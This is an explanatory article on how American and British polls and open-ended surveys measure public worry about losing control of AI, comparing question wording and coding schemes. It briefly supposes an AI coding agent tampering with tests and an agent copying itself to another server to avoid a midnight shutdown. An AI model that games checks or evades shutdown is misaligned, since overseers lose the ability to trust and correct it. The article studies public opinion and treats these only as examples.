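# What ordinary people mean when they say AI could become uncontrollable

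## What does a survey question about losing control of AI ask?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people would otherwise do, such as recognising speech, writing text or choosing between job applicants. The most capable systems are general-purpose, so one model can translate a letter, write a program and, as an "agent", carry out a long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. Researchers, governments and AI companies have argued for years over whether people could lose control of such systems, and pollsters now ask the public versions of that question. Four American polls included such a question within about three weeks in September and October 2026.

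Commentators often cite the answers as evidence of public concern about misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. The fear is that far more capable systems could pursue unintended aims in ways people fail to notice or cannot stop. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could get out of control may mean this, but they may also be thinking of a fraudster using a voice-cloning tool, or of a parliament whose laws are ten years behind the technology.

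### Eight questions and their wording

A loss-of-control item is a survey question that asks whether, or how much, the respondent thinks humans could lose control of AI. None of the eight questions below uses quite those words, though news reports treat several of them as if they did.

The oldest question comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. YouGov (2026), a polling company, asked 1,099 adult citizens two more in a web survey from 31 March to 2 April. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported another from The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters. The remaining four are from autumn 2026. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico survey of just over 2,000 adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)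 came out the same day. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. A week later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, covered a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

| Pollster and date | What the question was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Which statement fits better: comfortable with the present amount of control, or "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life" | 61% want more control |
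| YouGov, March–April 2026 | How concerned, if at all, about AI resulting in "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | How concerned, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
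| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | How great the chance is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds at least "moderate" |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
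| AP-NORC, October 2026, in Ortutay and Sanders | How important it is for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 8 in 10 extremely or very important |

The Pew and YouGov rows follow the printed questionnaires. The other five follow the pollster's or the reporter's account, which may differ from what respondents heard or read.

Only the AP-NORC question mentions human control of AI itself, and it is about what the government should do. A respondent who thinks engineers have AI under control can still call it extremely important that the government keeps it that way. The headline on Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) had 8 in 10 Americans wanting AI "kept under human control", which is a fair summary, but the figure doesn't measure how many Americans think control could slip.

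Four of the questions are about human extinction or survival, with results from 27% to 73%. Some of that spread must come from differences in what people had to estimate. The Argument asked what was likely, Politico asked how large the chance was, and YouGov and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were. "Potentially threaten" is also a much weaker phrase than "cause the end of". But the polls also differ in who answered and when. On its question about the end of the human race, YouGov (2025) found that concern rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June, and the 45% of spring 2026 is within the margin of error of the June figure. The Quinnipiac result came half a year later, after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents. Without an experiment that varies only the wording, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from it.

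A survey question about extinction specifies the outcome but not the cause. AI could contribute to extinction without anyone losing control of it, for example if it obeyed every instruction from someone building a pathogen that kills everyone. Humans could also permanently lose control of an AI system and survive.

CBS News came closer to describing misalignment by specifying that the models act on their own. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The 33% doesn't show how many people worry about autonomous agents, because many of the 52% may fear both.

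The most general question mentions no harm at all. In March 2026, interviewers for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked "How concerned are you about AI", and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. The question is not about losing control of AI, but a journalist could easily report its result alongside YouGov's 80% on human oversight. Headline writers can also misrepresent what a poll measured. The Politico figures, as Landymore reports them, are estimates of likelihood, but the headline writer presented them as terror.

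### Who has control, and over what?

Somebody has control, and has it over something. If a question leaves out either part, the respondent has to supply it.

Pew Research Center specified both the "who" and the "what". The "who" is the respondent, and the "what" is the AI they encounter in an ordinary week, such as the chatbot that answers when they ring the bank or the software that reads their job application. Pew first asked how much control people thought they had in whether AI "is used in your life". Some 13% chose a great deal or quite a bit, and 57% chose not too much or none. It then asked the question in the table, and 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in August 2024, while 17% were comfortable and 21% were not sure.

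Whether humans could still switch off an advanced system is a different question from Pew's, because it differs in who would have control and what they would control. A person may be sick of chatbots without doubting that the company could turn them off, while someone who enjoys using AI at home may worry deeply about what laboratories are building. Pew's 61% therefore doesn't measure how many people fear losing control of AI, even though "control" is the key word in the question.

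Specialists have also had trouble with the word "control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even lengthy discussions of loss of control seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat it as always relative to who is in control and at what level. Most writing on the subject, they say, uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain the AI. They separate this from people losing control of things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. On their account, enough disruption would cause this second kind of loss even if no AI gained control of anything.

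The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, comes closest to giving an agreed expert meaning. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path" to regaining control. This excludes systems that a criminal or a company still directs, however little the public can do about them, and faults that engineers can quickly fix. The experts judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

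*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists misalignment with human intent as one possible source of this risk, alongside deception, self-replication and power-seeking. A misaligned system can still remain under human control if its operators notice the problem and shut it down.

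### Six things a respondent might picture

The course of events that a respondent pictures when answering is a scenario. Someone who agrees that AI could become uncontrollable might be picturing any of these six:

- Malfunction: an AI system breaks down or makes errors. A hospital's triage program takes a heart attack for indigestion and nobody catches it.
- Misuse: people use AI to do harm on purpose. A gang clones a daughter's voice to get money out of her parents.
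- Concentrated power: a few companies or governments control AI and nobody can restrain them. One firm's system handles half a country's payments, and the firm changes the terms whenever it likes.
- Failure to govern: AI develops faster than laws and institutions can respond. A legislature finally passes its rules for chatbots in the year that agents replace them.
- Dependence: people hand so much to AI that they can no longer manage without it. A port stands still during an outage because nobody on the shift knows how to plan the loading by hand.
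- Autonomous goals: an AI system acts on aims of its own against human wishes. An agent that is due to shut down at midnight copies itself to another server at ten to twelve.

The scenario in which AI has autonomous goals is the closest to misalignment and fits the expert definition of loss of control most easily. Pollsters can ask about the other scenarios by name, and people worry about those too. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 77% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about growing human dependency on technology, 74% about the concentration of power in technology companies, and 69% about AI making crime easier.

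The six categories overlap. Malfunction can be hard to separate from autonomous goals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside invented facts and faulty code. An agent that wipes a database because it misread an instruction looks, from the outside, much like one that wipes it in pursuit of some aim, and "It goes wrong and we can't stop it" describes both. Misuse can also turn into autonomous goals if a criminal releases an agent and then can't stop it.

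Concentrated power and failure to govern are even harder to separate, since when a company is beyond restraint, it is usually because no law restrains it. Ortutay and Sanders quote a science teacher in Utah who described both scenarios in one complaint, saying the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want" and would not regulate them.

Finally, one form of dependence leads to the same outcome as the expert scenarios. Chin and colleagues point to work by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from what people want as AI does more of the work of running them. This can happen without any machine rebelling. A respondent who says "we'll rely on it so much that we can't go back" may mean that people will lose a skill, or that humans will lose their influence over the future. A pollster who sees only a ticked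 box can't tell which.

### How two people come to tick the same box

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps, which Cibelli Hibben and de Jong list in *Cognitive Interviewing* as comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. People work out what the question means, search their memory for anything relevant, form a view from what they find, and fit that view to one of the available answers.

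YouGov's item on "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" doesn't specify whose oversight or which decisions. Suppose a nurse and a programmer both answer it. The nurse takes it to mean doctors letting software decide who gets a bed, while the programmer takes it to mean people no longer monitoring AI agents. Each then tries to remember something to base an answer on. The nurse remembers a patient whom the software sent home too early, and the programmer remembers an article about an agent that got around its restrictions.

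The nurse then judges that the harm is limited but already happening, while the programmer judges that it is improbable in any given year but would be catastrophic. A question about concern lets people weigh likelihood and severity however they like, and the two judgments differ more than one might expect. In the poll that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Both the nurse and the programmer choose "very concerned", as did 57% of the sample. The nurse's answer is about malfunction, and partly about dependence, while the programmer's is about autonomous goals, but the published percentage includes both as the same opinion.

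Some respondents will have very little to base an answer on. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 48% had heard or read only a little about AI and 5% nothing at all. An answer that someone without a prior view makes up on the spot is called a non-attitude, and it looks like any other answer in the results. The answer options affect how many non-attitudes a poll collects. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race, it offered "not sure" as an option, and 18% chose it. Quinnipiac's general question in March offered four levels of concern but no "not sure" option, and only 2% gave no answer. The questions differ too much for a clean comparison, but leaving out "not sure" probably made some difference.

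The nurse and the programmer illustrate a problem of construct validity. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) explains that a construct is an abstract characteristic that nobody can observe directly and that researchers measure through questions. Its example is trust, which a survey might measure by asking how reliable or competent someone seems. Construct validity is the degree to which a question measures the idea it is said to measure, so it depends on how people use the answers. The oversight item, with its 80% result, may be a decent measure of unease about automated decisions but a poor measure of concern about misalignment.

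A larger sample doesn't fix this. If respondents misread a question in different ways, some of the errors may cancel out. But if most of them read "oversight" the way the nurse does, the result is biased as a measure of concern about misalignment, and the bias is as large with ten thousand respondents as with one thousand. To use the 80% as a measure of that concern, a researcher would have to show that people who tick "very concerned" tend to be thinking of AI with autonomous goals, and that people who worry only about fraud or bad software tend to answer differently.

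Such checks are scarce in this field. Dreksler and colleagues, who drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, listed too little use of validated measures among the field's main gaps. A simpler and older remedy is to let people explain their answers, as Pew Research Center did in 2025. Of the respondents who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, 17% gave a main reason related to human control of AI.

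## How many people raise loss of control without being prompted?

In June 2025, about one American adult in ten raised loss of control without being prompted, judging by the reasons Pew Research Center collected from people who rated AI's risks as high. Perhaps half of those had something like an AI takeover in mind. In other surveys with open-ended questions, the figure ranges from 3% to 34%, depending on who answered, what they were asked and how researchers sorted the answers.

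In an open-ended response, people answer in their own words, and researchers later sort the answers into categories. A closed question offers a fixed list of answers. Someone who writes about loss of control unasked probably had the idea already, so open-ended responses should contain fewer opinions made up on the spot. But they also undercount how many people hold a belief, because people leave out beliefs that don't come to mind while they are typing.

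### From 17% to one adult in ten

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 people and chose half of them for an open question about AI's risks to society. Within that half, it asked only the 1,515 who had rated the risks as high or very high to give "the main reason" for their rating. The most common reasons were damage to human abilities and relationships (27%) and to the accuracy of information (18%). Concern over human control of AI came third, at 17%, which Pew divided into "AI taking over" (9%) and "No control over AI" (8%). Another 11% said that people would use AI for bad purposes such as scams, 9% named job loss, and 16% did not answer.

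In the full sample, 57% rated the risks as high or very high, and 17% of that group raised control, which is about 10% of all adults. The same calculation gives about 5% of adults for "AI taking over". The 10% figure has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point either way. Blank answers could shift it slightly more, because 20% of the people who wrote something raised control. If those who left the box blank would have answered in the same way, the figure for all adults would be nearer 12%.

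Far more than 10% of adults may believe that humans could lose control of AI, because the question asked for a main reason. Someone who expects AI to take their daughter's job next spring and to escape human control in thirty years will probably write about the job. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pew counted several reasons when people gave them, but each person's answer fell into only about 1.3 categories on average, so most people seem to have given one reason. The 43% of adults who rated the risks as medium or low, or weren't sure, weren't asked for a reason, though someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in fifty might reasonably call the risk "medium".

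How often people mention control also depends on what they are asked to explain. Pew Research Center asked the other half of its sample about AI's benefits, and 421 people who had rated these as low gave their main reason. Only 7% of them mentioned human control, while 27% said that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Among those explaining why they rated the risks as high, 22% said this. Dependence can explain either rating, but loss of control is an odd reason to rate the benefits as low.

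So at least 10% of Americans had some worry about control in mid-2025. The share who feared a machine with aims of its own could be lower, because not everyone in the category wrote about such a machine.

### What counts as "control"

Researchers sort open-ended responses with a codebook, which is a list of categories and rules for applying them. A scenario appears separately in the results only if they give it its own category instead of grouping it with something else.

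To illustrate the 17%, Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a man in his sixties who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He expected the technology to develop faster than people could anticipate its effects, making it extremely difficult to put plans, policies and laws in place. He is describing the failure-to-govern scenario and doesn't mention an AI system acting against anyone's wishes. The quotation shows that Pew counted at least some such answers as concern about control, though it can't show how common they were. The codebook has no category for regulation, so coders had few other places to put an answer about slow lawmakers.

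Even the phrase "AI taking over" is ambiguous. Pew also quotes a schoolteacher who listed curiosity, problem-solving and creativity as human traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us". Pew placed her answer under the erosion of human abilities, which is surely right, since the rest of it is about children learning to think. But if someone types only "AI will take over", a coder can't know whether they mean classrooms, jobs or the world. The 5% of adults in the "AI taking over" category is Pew's closest count of people who mention AI having its own goals, and it probably includes some who meant something else.

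Merging categories can remove even more detail. In June 2023 the pollster forsa telephoned 1,506 people for the German government, and about 70% agreed with the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". Respondents who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, also explained why in their own words. The survey team sorted their worries into 18 categories, and *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) combined these into five themes for a statistical model. One theme puts misuse together with weak regulation. Another covers fears of losing control, autonomy or freedom because of AI, so someone who fears a rogue machine has the same code as someone who resents software making choices for them.

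### Interviews conducted by AI

An interviewer can ask people what they meant, and AI has made it cheap to do this with large numbers of people. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to 1,263 adults in the United Kingdom. The participants had volunteered to chat with it and don't represent the British public. People who refuse to discuss AI with an AI are presumably missing from the sample.

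The interviewer asked people to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies and followed up based on their answers, with up to 12 questions in all. Software then sorted the conversations into 14 themes. About 26% of interviewees touched on "Safety and catastrophic risk", which covers loss of human control, weapons, military use and long-term threats to humanity. YouGov describes these people as worried about a catastrophic ending, but someone who talked only about armed drones would fit the theme. The 26% can't be split to show how many talked about losing control.

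Worries about control also appear under other themes. Human oversight has its own theme, and 27% of interviewees discussed regulation, governance and corporate power, a theme that covers both failure to govern and concentrated power. Under misuse, which 32% touched on, YouGov quotes a man who feared that someone could fake a child's voice to alarm a parent. He was "also concerned about the potential loss of control", but didn't say who would lose it or over what. One conversation could count towards several themes, so he may also be among the 26%.

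The gap between the 26% and Pew's 17% may come from how the questions were asked, so it doesn't show that Britons worry more than Americans. Twelve questions give people many more chances to raise a subject than a single answer box does, and a follow-up may lead them to something they wouldn't have raised on their own. An opening prompt about company bosses also invites complaints about companies.

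Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used a similar method and found a much lower figure. In December 2025, Anthropic had its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. Users first described what they hoped for from AI, then said whether it could develop in ways contrary to what they valued. Claude also sorted the answers, assigning each person as many categories as applied, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. "Existential risk", a category that includes AI becoming uncontrollable or misaligned as well as human extinction, was raised by 6.7%.

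The interviewees had chosen to use an AI product and kept using it, which probably lowers the figure. Anthropic's categories lower it too. Anthropic counted weapons and military AI as malicious use, while YouGov counted them as catastrophic risk. Anthropic also had a separate category for autonomy and agency, at 21.9%, which includes AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. A researcher who defines loss of control as humans no longer making the decisions could reasonably combine this category with existential risk, which would cover between 22% and 29% of interviewees, depending on how many raised both. The same interviews could therefore support a report that 7% of users worry about losing control of AI, or that about a quarter do.

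### What AI researchers wrote

AI researchers are far more likely than the public to know what misalignment is, but the largest survey to ask them an open question gives little sign that they bring it up much more often. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of people who had recently posted AI papers online. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

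Most of the common answers were about what people do with AI. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk was at only 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise this last figure and take it as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

Similar worries also appear under "alignment and control", a separate category from "existential risk" that holds another 4.0% of answers. One researcher in this category feared that AI would make high-stakes decisions without anyone knowing whether it was aligned with human interests. The headline figure of 3% excludes that answer, though it plainly expresses concern about misalignment. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that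 the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Together the two categories hold at most 7.4% of answers, since some answers may have received both codes. Adding "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) brings the maximum to about 10%.

The best comparison is with Pew's 10% of all American adults, because O'Donovan's team asked all its respondents the question, however worried they were. Pew's category also included at least some answers about slow regulation. O'Donovan's team counted researchers' answers about regulation separately, at 4.0%, and that figure includes complaints about too much regulation as well as too little. Combining it with existential risk and alignment to form a broad category like Pew's would give a total of 11% at most. Under that grouping, researchers and the public raise loss of control about equally often.

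The researchers' figures are also minimums, because someone seriously worried about misalignment could be even more worried about fraud. The figures are more than two years old, and only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey. Over three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey is less informative about the companies that build the most capable systems. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI as capable as people across most tasks) was inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

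Some researchers brought up rogue AI to dismiss it. One wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and then complained about how people deploy much stupider systems. The team put this answer under malicious use. A search for the word "rogue" would have put it in the wrong category. The team tried software that groups answers by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted all the answers by hand. One team member drafted 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and after discussion the team used 51.

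Karanam acknowledges that sorting answers by hand involves the coders' judgement, and the categories for misuse were especially hard to keep apart. The codebook describes "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, which sounds like carelessness, but its example is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Misuse was the most common worry among the specialists surveyed, yet few of them specified who would misuse AI or how. It would be unfair to expect more precision from members of the public who spend half a minute on a survey question.

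### One answer, four codebooks

The same answer can count toward different totals depending on the categories used to sort it. If someone writes, "They're rushing ahead, and soon nobody will be able to stop it," a coder using Pew's list would probably choose "No control over AI". A coder using O'Donovan's list could apply "speed", "regulation" and "alignment and control" all at once. Anthropic's classifier might label the answer as governance or existential risk, and YouGov's might label it as catastrophic risk or corporate power.

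The table gives the nearest category in each codebook for each of the six scenarios. The percentages come from different questions and different groups of people, so they aren't comparable across a row.

| Scenario | Pew Research Center, worried US adults | YouGov, UK volunteers | O'Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers | Anthropic, Claude users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | AI mistakes (3%) | Information reliability and bias (second most mentioned theme) | Performance (4.0%) | Unreliability (26.7%) |
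| Misuse | Bad purposes, such as scams and hacking (11%) | Misuse and online harms (32%) | Malicious use (10.6%) | Malicious use (13.0%) |
| Concentrated power | Distrust of tech companies (2%) | Shares a theme with regulation (27%) | Power concentration (3.9%) | None of its own |
| Failure to govern | None | Shares a theme with corporate power (27%) | Regulation (4.0%) | Governance (14.7%) |
| Dependence | Too dependent, think less, or lazy (22%) | Part of education and skills (27%) | Overuse (3.3%), deskilling (2.3%) | Cognitive atrophy (16.3%) |
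| Autonomous goals | AI taking over (9%) | Part of catastrophic risk (26%) | Existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) | Existential risk (6.7%) |

The Pew column alone could give the impression that no American worries about laws falling behind, although the man in his sixties wrote a whole paragraph about it. Readers can't tell from the YouGov column alone whether any interviewee pictured an AI system with aims of its own.

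All four codebooks have a category for misuse. Three also have a separate category for takeover or existential risk, and in those three people mention misuse more often, though by only two points in Pew's survey. People also choose misuse more often from a list. When Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans which of 20 harms worried them, they chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Since the order is the same with or without a list, the codebooks are unlikely to fully explain why misuse ranks higher.

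### Unprompted lists of what could end humanity

Researchers have also asked people what might cause human extinction, without mentioning AI. This is a stricter test than asking what worries them about AI, because respondents have to think of AI themselves.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, has asked Americans several times to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It recruits about 300 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. Otto reported in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that it had reached 24% by December 2025, and it was 34% in the summer of 2026.

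With so few respondents, the three-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance, but the ten-point rise in 2026 probably isn't. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself. It is more confident in the upward trend, and suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue agents may explain the latest jump. If the general public has moved in the same direction, Pew's 10% from June 2025 underestimates how many people would raise loss of control today.

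The largest survey of this kind dates from the summer of 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three likely causes of extinction, and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters (10%) but far fewer than climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) or an asteroid or other cosmic event (25%).

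About 17% had chosen AI when an earlier YouGov poll included it in a list. People picked fewer items in that poll, which should have lowered the figure for every cause, and the figure for climate change was much lower. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for why the figure for AI was higher. People may not think of AI unless somebody mentions it, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so because it sounds silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list makes it seem respectable. The second explanation would also make the American trend harder to interpret. After months of news about rogue agents, writing "AI" is less embarrassing than it was in 2022, so the share naming it could rise even if beliefs stayed the same.

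Respondents also had only three spaces, so a person who considers AI a serious threat but ranks it fourth, after war, climate change and disease, would leave it out. The Observatory would then classify them as unaware. Rethink Priorities noticed that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI more often than others did. It suspected this was partly because they named climate change less often and so had a space left.

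Most answers are only a few words long, so the coding rules are simple. Rethink Priorities had a language model sort the answers into 20 categories, checked the results by hand, and counted any reference to robots or AI. The Existential Risk Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". Neither rule requires any mention of control. Someone who lists "AI" with "nuclear war" and "asteroid" could be picturing a machine that turns against people, a general who lets software launch the missiles, or a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus.

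## What do people picture when they say AI could become uncontrollable?

When people describe their fears about AI at any length, they talk about other people more often than about a machine with aims of its own. They describe bosses who want to replace them, scammers who fake a relative's voice, and politicians who let technology companies write the rules. Some talk about themselves and say they are no longer sure they could read a contract without help. People also mention a machine that acts against human wishes, but usually so briefly that it is hard to tell what they imagine it doing.

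Most of the researchers below asked about AI in general, not about losing control of it. The answers they quote show what people already picture, but a poll question about "control" might bring a different picture to mind. Researchers also probably prefer to publish vivid quotations, so the counts are a better guide to how common a picture is.

### Machines that get things wrong

Most people who describe AI malfunctioning have experienced it. In Anthropic's interviews with about 81,000 Claude users, 37% mentioned that unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions, and almost four in five of those had seen it happen. An employee in Brazil had to take photos to convince the AI that it was wrong, and compared it to "a person who wouldn't admit their mistake". An American researcher described "a large, slow hallucination", a series of confident answers that were consistent with each other but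 wrong.

Neither of them lost control in the experts' sense, since both could close the window. But a coder who read only the Brazilian's sentence might be unsure how to classify it, because many people would also describe an AI system with its own aims as a machine that won't accept correction.

Some people fear being held responsible for AI's errors, as well as the errors themselves. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 American adults, matched to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, to write down what they feared and hoped for from AI. One participant feared that AI would misdiagnose patients and wrote, "I am worried that us healthcare workers will be liable for their mistakes".

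Researchers can separate malfunction from other scenarios by asking about one at a time. In *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 295 Americans chose a task for AI, then described separately the harm if the AI failed at the task and the harm if somebody misused it. Neither question allowed for an AI that pursues its own goals. The more advanced of the two imaginary systems "can follow any instruction you give it", so anyone who expected it to disobey would have had to contradict the question.

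### People with a powerful tool

People tend to picture misuse concretely. Participants in the study by Moreira and colleagues wrote about fake videos of public figures and "AI impersonating the voices of loved ones". The researchers counted 55 mentions of misinformation, most of them about deepfakes, and another 66 of "irresponsible use". The second theme covers crime, unauthorised surveillance, exploitation by companies and governments, and AI's energy consumption. They concluded that the underlying fear in this theme was that people would misuse AI if nobody regulated it properly. Because the 66 mentions combine misuse, concentrated power and failure to govern, they can't show how many people were thinking of criminals.

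Answers about weapons are also hard to classify. A British interviewee told Anthropic, "Right now a human has to sit and decide to harm someone else", and thought that without this step people would sleep better while doing more harm. Anthropic published the quotation under malicious use, which is fair, since somebody still sends the weapon. But the speaker objects that no human makes the final decision, so the answer would also fit Anthropic's category for autonomy and agency. Many people would say a drone that picks its own targets is out of human control, even if it carries out every order from the army that owns it.

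### Employers, governments and billionaires

Misuse of AI is hard to distinguish from concentrated power when the person misusing it runs a country. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked Americans in 2023 about a public warning from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) on the risk of extinction, and had them explain their answers. One person who rejected the warning said people were "in much more danger from governments" that use AI on their own citizens than from a rogue AI. A pollster who asked only about extinction would have recorded this person as unworried.

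British focus groups talked more about the rich. *What the UK public thinks about AI* draws on five groups and on a survey of 2,911 adults that Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran in December 2025. Asked who would benefit from AI, a participant called Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." In the survey, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% expected it to benefit the working or middle class.

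The report presents this as a belief that every group produced unprompted, but that overstates it, since Mira was answering a direct question. Someone can also expect billionaires to make most of the money and still believe that a court could stop them, so who benefits is a separate question from who has control. Some participants did connect the two. Stephen, a retiree in the West Midlands, said that "the 1% control the 99%", but he was talking about power in general, with AI as the latest example.

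Young Americans have described something similar at work. In *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a pollster recalls focus groups held for The New York Times. Participants worried that AI was shifting power and control from workers and people hoping to find work to companies and employers. They picture AI as under control, and worry that employers have that control. The essay opens with a milder case, in which Formula 1 drivers complain that AI now helps decide how their engines deploy power, though nothing in the complaint suggests that the cars disobey the engineers.

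The pollster also reports that when voters had to say which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI "falling out of human control", they leaned towards the economy. The essay gives neither the percentages nor the sample size, so this is weak evidence. The pollster argues that for workers and business leaders the two "go hand in hand", so the result doesn't necessarily mean that voters care less about control than about money. A call-centre worker who expects an AI system to take their job could choose the economy, because they'd lose their wages, or human control, because they'd have no say in the decision. The question separates worry about job losses from worry about rogue machines only among voters who already associate "human control" with rogue machines.

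Business owners use the word in yet another, more commercial sense. In the pollster's research with owners and senior executives, 86% agreed that their business should make it a priority to have full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models it uses, and 56% were concerned that competitors would benefit from AI models trained on their organisation's data. An executive who calls control of AI a serious concern might be thinking of a supplier's terms.

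### A technology nobody can stop

The man Pew quoted on regulation thought society would be too slow. People in the British focus groups blamed the industry's influence more than slowness. Rory, a clinician in the National Health Service, said the governing Labour Party's position on AI was "written by the tech industry that they're regulating". Nita, a civil servant, said that current and former staff of the leading AI companies filled the government's advisory bodies, along with a few think tanks that those companies fund. Both describe a failure to govern but attribute it to concentrated power, so a researcher categorizing their answers could justify either category.

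According to *What the UK public thinks about AI*, 80% of British adults distrust the government's ability to control AI. "Control" here means something close to "regulate". Someone who believes every chatbot does exactly what its maker wants could easily be among the 80%, and might be more worried because of that belief.

Other people doubt that anyone could stop AI, even with laws against it. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) describes a survey of 1,078 UK adults, done before the current chatbots existed. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and the researchers asked them why. Some said AI was "out of the bottle now", or that technology would advance whether the results were good or bad. One wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". Another thought companies would "go ahead regardless of what the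 individual thinks".

These respondents think the development of AI can't be stopped, which could be true even if no AI system misbehaves. "Uncontrollable" is a natural word for this. Of the six scenarios, failure to govern fits best, but it doesn't fit very well. The man in Pew's survey wanted faster laws, whereas someone who thinks AI is already unstoppable may expect laws to make no difference.

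A worry that people don't understand AI can also look like a worry about how it is governed. To illustrate its governance category, Anthropic quotes an Australian marketer who asked, "How do you develop something responsibly when you have yet to understand its capabilities?" The marketer might want better rules, but could equally be worried about misalignment, which some researchers fear because engineers build systems they don't fully understand. A follow-up question would probably have clarified which the marketer meant.

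How often people raise governance varies by region. In the same interviews, 18% of people in North America and 19% in Oceania raised it, compared with 12% in East Asia, where people more often worried about losing the ability to think for themselves. Anthropic describes this as a difference between worrying about who owns and controls AI and worrying about what it does to the person using it. The interviewees were Claude users, who may not be typical of their countries, but pollsters who translate a question about losing control of AI for use around the world should expect what people typically picture to vary by language.

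### Forgetting how to manage alone

People describe dependence as happening gradually and with their consent. A lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" A student in South Korea got excellent grades by memorising the AI's answers, and felt ashamed. Both still decide when to use AI, but they fear losing a skill. About 17% of Anthropic's interviewees discussed this loss of skill, and nearly half of those had seen it first-hand, in themselves or in others. Teachers were especially likely to have seen it, presumably in their pupils.

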